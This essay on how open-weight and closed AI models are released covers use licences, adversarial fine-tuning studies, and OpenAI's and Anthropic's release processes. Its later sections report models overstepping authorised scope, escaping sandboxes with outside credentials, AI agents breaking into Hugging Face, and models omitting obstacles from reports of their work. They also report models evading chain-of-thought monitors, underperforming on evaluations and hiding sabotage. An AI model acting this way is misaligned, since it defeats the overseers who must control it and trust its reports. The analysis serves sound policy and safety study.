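The medical clause looks like a precaution more against BLOOM's mistakes than against malicious users. The license doesn't name weapons or hacking, so only the ban on breaking the law covers them.

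Anyone who shares BLOOM must bind recipients to the same restrictions in an enforceable agreement. The same duty applies to a company that only hosts the model for customers, and to anyone who shares a model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. The licence also reserves a right to restrict use remotely and to update the model electronically, but BigScience had no practical way to do either on other people's computers.

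When yjernite invited comments, one user raised a serious concern about the clause on machine-written text. Read literally, the clause applies "in any context", so a person who drafts a birthday message with BLOOM would have to label it. Rules that cover so much harmless behaviour are hard to take seriously as a whole.

In August 2022, BigScience adapted the licence so that developers could attach it to other models. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of that version's wording, questions how much the drafters meant to pursue unethical users rather than only express ethical concern.

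### Adoption and enforcement

Many developers copied the idea. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted such licences on Hugging Face up to January 2024, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count.

| Date | Share of licensed models under behavioural-use licences | Number of models |
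|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 1% | 209 |
| January 2023 | 10% | 4,035 |
| January 2024 | 24% | 41,700 |
| 2025 | 12.1% | about 78,000 |

(The last number is 12.1 per cent of the almost 650,000 models that stated a licence. The earlier figures leave out Llama 2's licence, which covered another 3,566 models in January 2024, so the two counts may not match exactly.)

The share halved after January 2024, even though the number of models kept rising, because the number under other licences rose faster. By 2025, 61.5 per cent of licensed models had ordinary open-source licences.

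Some of the early growth probably came from modified versions of Stable Diffusion, which had to keep its restrictions if they were shared. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences, and McDuff and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion's use of one. The licences also ranked lower by downloads than by number of models, so people were more likely to download a model with no list of forbidden uses.

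Four developers told McDuff's team why they had chosen behavioural-use licences. Several wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it. One said that writing a licence was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have".

Other developers have changed their minds about restricting use. Stability AI moved Stable Diffusion from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI removed restrictions from its training dataset Dolma, which allowed it to use the Apache 2.0 licence for the models trained on that data.

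McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had tested the use clauses in court. They also found very few tools to help developers discover violations, which is the first step in enforcement. A program that scans code can detect that a product contains a licensed model, but it usually can't determine whether the product uses that model to write a novel or to harass someone.

In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model, although the company's terms forbade military use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) took the episode as a sign that a licence gives little practical security once the weights are public.

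The licences can still influence people who want to obey them. A hospital's lawyers will read BLOOM's ban on medical advice and probably tell the hospital to use a different model. A fraudster, who is already breaking the law, will ignore the licence's restrictions.

#### Why the Open Source Initiative excludes these licences

Free software rests on four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study it, to share it, and to share changed versions. A licence that forbids certain uses removes the first freedom. McDuff and colleagues recount that the Open Source Initiative began drafting its definition of open-source AI partly in response to the spread of behavioural-use licences. The definition keeps the four freedoms, so a model whose licence forbids even one use isn't open source, however reasonable the ban.

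Dropping the restrictions is not enough to meet the definition either. DeepSeek's R1 allows any use, but the definition also requires the code and, where the developer can release it, the training data. Very few models qualify. The dispute over licences is therefore partly about the name, and a developer who cares more about preventing harm than about calling a model "open source" can give up the name and keep the restrictions.

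### Model cards and gated downloads

Hugging Face gives every model a page where the uploader can publish a model card, name a licence and gate the download, but it leaves most of this to the uploader's judgement. McDuff and colleagues found no stated licence on more than a million of the 1.7 million models they examined.

A model card takes little effort to write and helps honest users avoid mistakes, for example by warning them that a model performs badly in some languages, but it doesn't restrict how people use the model. Gating does a little more, because the developer learns who asked for the files and can turn people away. But a gated model can still leak, as the first Llama did.

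Hugging Face has occasionally stepped in, as when it disabled the notorious model GPT-4chan after its release. But the site's ordinary practice doesn't amount to a set of conditions that every developer must meet before publishing.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Licences, model cards and access gates all depend on the user's cooperation. OpenAI ran a study that assumed users would not cooperate before it published gpt-oss in August 2025.

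Developers of open models had often estimated harm by reporting how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model, so its original refusal rate may not predict how the retrained version will behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore altered the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, and tested the results. They made versions that no longer refused and versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology or in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They did not publish the altered versions.

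OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the "High" level in OpenAI's frontier safety framework, a written policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required protections. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

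The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run further tests.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on the other three | Best overall, but close to at least one rival on most tests |
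| Biology, with SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse on every test | No comparison |

One result shows why the alterations mattered. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human experts. A developer who had tested only the finished product would have recorded a perfect safety result for a model that, after retraining, could outperform specialists on the same questions. (The altered model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.)

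In cybersecurity the alterations changed little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues altered only their own model, gpt-oss, and tested the other open models as released. This makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, so the finding that it added little risk beyond the other models is fairly reliable. But they used limited training data and basic tools, and a determined attacker might do better, so their estimate of what gpt-oss could do in absolute terms may be too low.

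OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even when altered. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI published the weights, and Wallace and colleagues said their results contributed to that decision.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, accepted in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the approach might seem sensible, but objected that OpenAI had judged itself by its own framework and without outside oversight. They also reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Critics can at least examine and dispute the numbers OpenAI published.

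### Inkling and release in steps

Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, combined several of these duties a year later. On 15 July 2026, it released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that accepts text, images and sound. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published on 31 July, describes three kinds of test.

The company's own staff tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to apply that knowledge. They also tried ordinary harmful requests and tasks in which the model operates other software. A third set of tests paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Inkling performed about as well as other open-weight models in each.

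Four outside organisations received early access:

- Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules on general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage work or notice that someone was testing it.

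By the company's account, the testers found no meaningful risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines made altered versions of Inkling to estimate the worst case, as OpenAI had with its own model. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add materially to the risk that open-weight models already posed. That is believable, since the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, an earlier Chinese open model, beat Inkling on most of the reasoning and coding tests the two shared.

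Thinking Machines recommends that developers widen access in steps. They might begin with a monitored API, then offer fine-tuning on their own servers or give vetted defenders early access, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. This is meant to give people time to use a capable model to repair their systems before attackers can download its weights. The company also thinks the steps must move quickly, since defenders learn little of use from an obsolete model.

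Inkling barely went through these steps. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights were on Hugging Face at launch, while Thinking Machines held back those of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. It published Inkling-Small on 30 July, about two weeks after the launch. Thinking Machines therefore released the larger model first, whereas OpenAI had released GPT-2 from the smallest version to the largest. Starting with the larger model makes some sense if the concern is how many people can run it, because Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of specialised memory even in compressed form, more than nearly any home computer has.

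Both versions carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't prohibit any uses. Thinking Machines advises people to add their own filters and not to use Inkling for medical or legal decisions without further training, checks and human oversight. BigScience did far less testing, but its licence required users to agree to far more, including its medical rule.

### Who can afford the duties

OpenAI's study required specialists, a great deal of computing and an outside partner. For one test, 12 biologists with doctorates answered questions to give the researchers a human score for comparison. Few universities or volunteer groups could do the same. If everyone had to, large companies would probably publish models and small ones would not, which is the concentration of power that many supporters of open release want to prevent.

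In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues accept that sharing powerful models safely takes continuing investment and staff, and say that developers committed to openness should be prepared to pay for it. This expectation is reasonable for Alibaba but much less so for a university laboratory.

A better reply is to match the duty to the developer and the model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each organisation take on the tasks for which it has, or could develop, the information and ability, especially where it is much better placed than others. Under that rule, the company that trained a large model would test whether it gives help with weapons, and a hobbyist who adapts it to write poetry would not have to repeat the work. Models also differ widely in size. Among the ten text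 generators that people downloaded most from Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

Shared tools can also reduce the cost. McDuff's team put a free licence generator online in March 2024, and people used it to write more than 300 licences in 14 months. No tool this simple exists for testing altered models. A non-profit group that trains a strong model would still need a public institute or a donor to pay for the testing.

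Cost also can't be the only reason developers skip these tests. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China, yet according to Petropoulos and colleagues it presented no tests comparable to OpenAI's.

### The rising baseline

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on marginal risk, which compares a new model with those already available, so the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new model scores 4 points higher on a test of dangerous biology than the best open model before it, and each developer calls that increase marginal. After ten releases, the best open model scores 40 points higher, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own model added very little.

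The gpt-oss study found something similar. Its altered model scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI judged the marginal risk to be small. Releases also build on each other through training data. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. Earlier open models therefore helped improve Inkling and also made it look less risky by comparison.

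Defenders of the test can reply that it describes a single decision correctly. The baseline rises because the world has changed, and a developer who ignores the change will make sacrifices that achieve nothing.

That reply works only for each developer considered alone, because the ten releases together raised the danger. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could push capabilities to high or critical levels without any one large jump, and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold measures absolute risk, since it stays the same no matter how many models rivals release. Thinking Machines wrote that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", and examined whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use. But its final conclusion only compared Inkling with other open models.

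A developer could also compare its model with the open models of a fixed date, say two years earlier, to reveal slow growth. Both methods are weak in the same way, because a fixed limit binds only the developers who adopt it. Once someone else publishes a model above the limit, the careful developer must again ask what its own restraint would achieve.

### Withholding what nobody can show to be safe

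*Beyond the Binary* would set the same limit on releasing weights for all developers. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels finished the report in July 2025 and posted it as a paper in February 2026. They want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks. If a developer can't release a model safely, they write, "it must not be released at all".

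Under this proposal, most models would remain open. If a model passed a defined danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet the people who use their records. Others could run experiments on it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

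The paper's main evidence for common thresholds is the inconsistency between companies. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help with weapons of mass destruction. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that these benchmarks don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody had set a common test that could settle the question.

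They also criticise groups like EleutherAI, which publish their data and code along with the weights. They argue that this helps other scientists repeat the work but also makes a model easier to retrain for harm, and that such groups usually have no formal process for deciding whether to release a model.

The proposal's strictness depends on what counts as showing that a model is safe. If a developer had to prove that no serious harm could follow, it could never release a capable model. Even after months in which OpenAI twice delayed gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues called their results noisy and acknowledged that there might be dangers they had not measured. If a developer had to show only that an altered model stays below an agreed threshold, gpt-oss might well have passed. Özcan and colleagues concede that even a careful process may not guarantee perfect safety, which suggests that they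 mean the milder standard.

Their middle tier is a gated download, so the files could leak, and a leak would do the most damage with models that are too dangerous for general release. A sandbox avoids that risk because the files never leave the developer's control, but researchers depend on the developer's continued permission, as the academics who lost access to Baldur did.

The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and that most of the world would therefore never have access to them. It suggests that developers who believe in openness could put more effort into helping people use existing open models, and less into publishing ever more powerful ones.

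## The case for controlled access and how closed laboratories decide

Özcan and colleagues would withhold from the public only models that no developer can show to be safe. Closed laboratories go further and offer none of their best models for public download, citing safety as one reason. In their view, a sufficiently capable model should stay on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use, block accounts and withdraw the model.

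The case for controlled access rests on the risk of rare but severe harm. If a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, a single success could outweigh millions of harmless conversations. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the model's refusals, so a developer has to keep the weights private if it wants its safeguards to last.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compared capable AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. Hendrycks runs a non-profit that studies AI risk, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They recommended that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium, and protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. They also wanted AI companies to detect and refuse malicious users, as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens. If a developer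 publishes a dangerous model's weights, malicious users can download them without having to steal them, and the developer can no longer screen who uses the model.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect because model weights are files, which can be copied and sent to a thousand people. This is a problem for closed laboratories too, since keeping a model private protects people only while the developer can guard its weights.

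### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei published his reply to the open-weights letter on 27 July 2026. American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". They are free apart from the computing needed to run them, and useful to businesses, developers and researchers. The condition about dangerous capabilities is important because the rest of his statement concerns models that might not meet it.

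Amodei described two "nightmare scenarios". In the first, which he fears most, an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful models than the United States and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks it doesn't matter whether such models have open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the army. In the second, people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models themselves have serious alignment problems. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because developers can hardly apply guardrails, monitor use or withdraw the model. But he argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't help, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

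He supports three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. China's own chip production is limited, so Amodei thinks it can't build models more powerful than America's without American chips.
- Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation. Training on another model's outputs takes much less computing than training from scratch, and he thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
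- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei wants the tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which might make open weights safer. The testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons, since that is in its interest too.

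According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, critics of the first two measures argue that withholding American chips mainly helps China's chip industry grow and that distillation is a legitimate technique.

The third measure bears most directly on release norms, but Amodei didn't explain what should happen to a model that fails the test. A closed developer can add a filter on its servers and try again. Users can remove a filter from an open-weight model, so its developer would have to take the dangerous ability out of the model itself or not publish it. The same test could therefore stop many more open models than closed ones. That is the right result if those open models really are more dangerous, but it would come close to banning the most capable of them.

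#### Where he disagrees with the letter

Amodei agreed with much of the open letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial rules should deal with improper distillation.

He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending a population would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccine development.

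The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The letter, which Microsoft and many other companies signed, says more cautiously that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and its argument about defenders concerns cyberattacks. Each side could be right about its own example. A software company can find a flaw with the same model an attacker would use, and can often release a fix within days, but nobody can vaccinate a country that quickly. A developer who publishes a model to help cyber defenders also publishes any information about viruses that the model contains, unless the developer can remove it.

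Controlled access also gives defenders an uncertain amount of time. A study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. Some defenders can do a lot in a few months. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead describes a year of work with Anthropic to secure the Firefox browser, in which each round with a new Claude model left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But Mozilla can update Firefox quickly for most of its users, and an organisation that runs old equipment will gain much less from a short head start.

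### How a closed release proceeds

OpenAI launched its closed model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company documented the steps before and after the launch in unusual detail, so Astra is a good example of how a closed laboratory decides how to release a model.

#### Thresholds and tests

The process begins with capability thresholds the company has written down in advance. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets a High and a Critical threshold and covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up the development of AI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover previously unknown flaws and work out how to attack a wide range of well-defended targets through them, with no human directing the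 details. OpenAI had treated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

A company that sets its thresholds early has less room to explain away an alarming result later. OpenAI tested Astra against the Critical threshold while still developing the model. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It slowed the release without waiting for proof, and by 1 September it had enough further evidence to place Astra above the threshold.

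Closed laboratories also test whether a model does harm when nobody has asked it to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

Anthropic ran a similar check on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. It put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave it more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The UK institute and two other outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release.

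Some of the improvement in these figures could come from the models behaving well because they suspect a test. Help Net Security reports that suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and its public version than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

#### Safeguards and sign-off

The framework requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, and a Critical model needs stronger ones during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment test that can block a model before employees use it. Open-weight norms focus on publication, but a model that can break into other companies' systems is dangerous while still in the laboratory. OpenAI's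 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this danger as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training, and the company paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened them.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests from outside users more reliably. The model can also respond more cautiously to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This safeguard works only if the developer knows who is asking.

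The same threshold therefore affects open and closed models differently. It roughly limits how capable an open-weight model can be, while a closed model can exceed it if the developer puts adequate safeguards in place before launch. OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that even altered versions stayed below the High threshold. It released Astra to the public even though the model passed High and reached Critical, because it thought its safeguards compensated for the added risk. Whether the closed model is safer depends on how well those safeguards work.

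People inside the company then approve the release. In an October 2025 chart of its safety process, OpenAI listed three internal governance bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group that reviewed gpt-oss, and listed government testing institutes as partners, alongside academics and other companies. Outsiders can warn the company, but the company decides. When OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

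#### System card, access and monitoring

A closed laboratory usually releases a model with a system card, which covers much more than a typical model card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training, internal use, dangerous capabilities, possible threats and safeguards, and a log of later changes. Outsiders can criticise the results but usually can't repeat the tests, because they can only use the model with its safeguards in place. With open weights, any well-equipped laboratory can rerun a test on the same files.

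OpenAI then widened access to Astra in steps. A limited set of organisations received it on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were to follow over the next few days. OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers. It acknowledged that this would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to repair their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The launch began only 27 days after the warning that Astra might be Critical. GPT-2's release took almost nine months from its first stage to its last, though unlike Astra it ended as a public download.

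Monitoring continues after the launch. OpenAI checks all outside use in which Astra operates tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, and says this takes significant computing power. Anthropic by default keeps conversations with Mythos for 30 days so that it can monitor them for safety, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). The signatories of the open-weights letter wanted customers to control their own data, and that is hard to combine with a developer who reads conversations to catch abuse. (Anthropic says that large customers can add safeguards of their own which make Mythos compatible with keeping no data.)

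Monitoring is also getting harder. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. In the Astra safety overview, OpenAI reported that the model controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and less often includes incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. In general, Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor. Still, the case for controlled access depends on the developer noticing trouble, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face until a week later.

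### Mythos Preview and the American order

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI did with Astra. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to security partners, including the network company Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos. This is the clearest example of controlled access giving defenders a head start, because the partners could look for flaws in important software before most attackers had a comparable tool.

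Anthropic released later versions in pairs, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic said that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer that version to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. In practice, Fable requires a paid plan or the API. When Fable's filters catch a request to write an attack program, or most requests for help with biology research, an older Claude model answers instead.

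Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer of these blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and claims that the protection is just as strong. If so, a large share of what the earlier version blocked was probably harmless. Such mistakes hinder honest biologists and security workers, but a closed developer can correct them for every user at once.

In June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to use its power of withdrawal, and the company pulled its Mythos-class models worldwide (iTnews, *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*). Cisco, Dragos and some other early testers kept access to Mythos Preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows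 Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The list included more than 100 companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026).

Meta could not have done anything like this with Llama. People who think a dangerous model needs an off switch can cite June 2026 as proof that closed models have one. Supporters of open weights can cite the same events, because a European public agency whose job is defence lost its tool as a result of a decision in Washington. The power to withdraw access also applies to legitimate users, and others besides the developer can force its use.

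### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its flagship. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI then briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

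The decision is good evidence that a closed laboratory will sometimes give up a product for safety. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for business customers and had investors to satisfy, so going almost two months without the planned update probably hurt its business. A developer of open weights can also shelve a model if it notices the fault before publication.

OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 make the decision harder to interpret. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's (2026) newsletter review of the system card, OpenAI reported that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing its work. The model also evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was under evaluation. OpenAI found it less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. GPT-6.2 Astra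 was the first model OpenAI had released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Leaving out obstacles closely resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found the problem much milder in the new model. But the framework's thresholds cover dangerous abilities, not how honest a model's reports must be, so the company's leaders had to use their own judgement. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for plainly admitting the self-improvement result, but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most.

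### Rules the developer can rewrite

Anthropic once promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. In February 2026 it dropped the promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. Its reason was that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) includes part of this reasoning.

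Anthropic's argument about pausing is serious, and it resembles EleutherAI's earlier defense of publishing its models, which was that others would soon build them anyway. If competition excuses a closed laboratory from stopping, it is hard to argue that it doesn't also excuse an open developer for publishing. Anthropic could answer that a company can stop training later but can't take back weights it has published. That difference is real, but it supports Anthropic's position only if the company does eventually stop.

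A promise to pause matters most when pausing would set a company back, which is also when the company has most reason to rewrite the promise. The events of August 2026 show that a company's conduct can be only loosely connected to its written promises. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. By November both companies had said that pacing development would make sense.

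Closed laboratories can reply that a written rule is useful even if it changes. Nobody knows in advance which tests and thresholds will matter, so a company that could never revise its framework would be stuck with its early mistakes. Publishing the rule also lets outsiders see when the company weakens it, which is how critics knew what Anthropic had given up. Many developers of open models have never published a rule that outsiders could check their conduct against.

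### Profit from closure

Closed laboratories earn money by selling access, so the safer choice is usually also the more profitable one for them. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape safety rules that keep out their smaller competitors. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, considered Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible. However, it thought restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities.

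By signing the letter, OpenAI and Google left Anthropic alone in defending a business model, so Anthropic attracted most of the criticism. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that all three companies still depend on that model, and The Decoder reported claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights after it signed.

Amodei answered the charge in his July statement. He acknowledged that banning Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". Nobody can check his goals, but it counts in his favour that he publicly opposed the measure that would have helped him most directly. But the measures he supports on chips and distillation would also hold back some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, although a large company can afford it more easily than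 a small one.

Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reported a longer reply from August. Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the technology, because models improve as developers spend more on building them. He thought open weights help a little but mostly move power to whoever owns the most chips. He said Anthropic had favoured policies that slow down frontier companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. He also supported an oversight body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. He argued that the right rules could constrain frontier companies and still leave room for open models.

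His point about chips is fair, since most people can't run the largest open models at home, but it doesn't address the complaint about dependence. A business can move an open model to another host but can use Claude only on Anthropic's terms.

Crootof warned in 2019 that a company might exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy. Anthropic's behaviour only partly fits that suspicion. According to The Decoder, Amodei's warnings about his own models helped prompt the American ban on them, which hurt the company and makes it less likely that the warnings were only marketing.

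### Companies that do both

Some companies publish some models and keep others private. Meta replaced Llama with the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, then released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August (*Hindustan Times*, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg urged lower American barriers for open models the same day. Muse Spark was the first model released under Alexandr Wang, who was in charge of Meta's AI work. He had earlier co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which urges protecting the weights of the most advanced models.

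OpenAI publishes gpt-oss and keeps its stronger models closed. A company worried about misuse would divide its models this way, and so would one that gives away only what doesn't compete with its paid products. Telling these motives apart would require seeing what a company does with a model that is safe to publish but whose release would cost it a lot of sales.

The usual practices still differ, though OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested their open models much more thoroughly than most open developers do.

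| Question | Typical open-weight release | Typical closed release |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer, which may be a company, a volunteer group or one person. The hosting site rarely intervenes. | The company's leaders, with advice from internal safety groups. A government occasionally intervenes. |
| What does the developer test? | General ability, and sometimes refusals. A few large developers also test altered versions for dangerous abilities. | Dangerous abilities against written thresholds, resistance to jailbreaks, and whether the model stays within its instructions. Outside groups often run some tests. |
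| What does it publish? | The weights, usually with a model card and often a licence. Some developers add code and training data. | A system card and a safety framework, but no weights. |
| Who gets access? | Anyone who can download and run the files, or rent a computer that can. A few developers require an application. | Users of the developer's or a partner's service. Only vetted organisations get the riskiest functions. |
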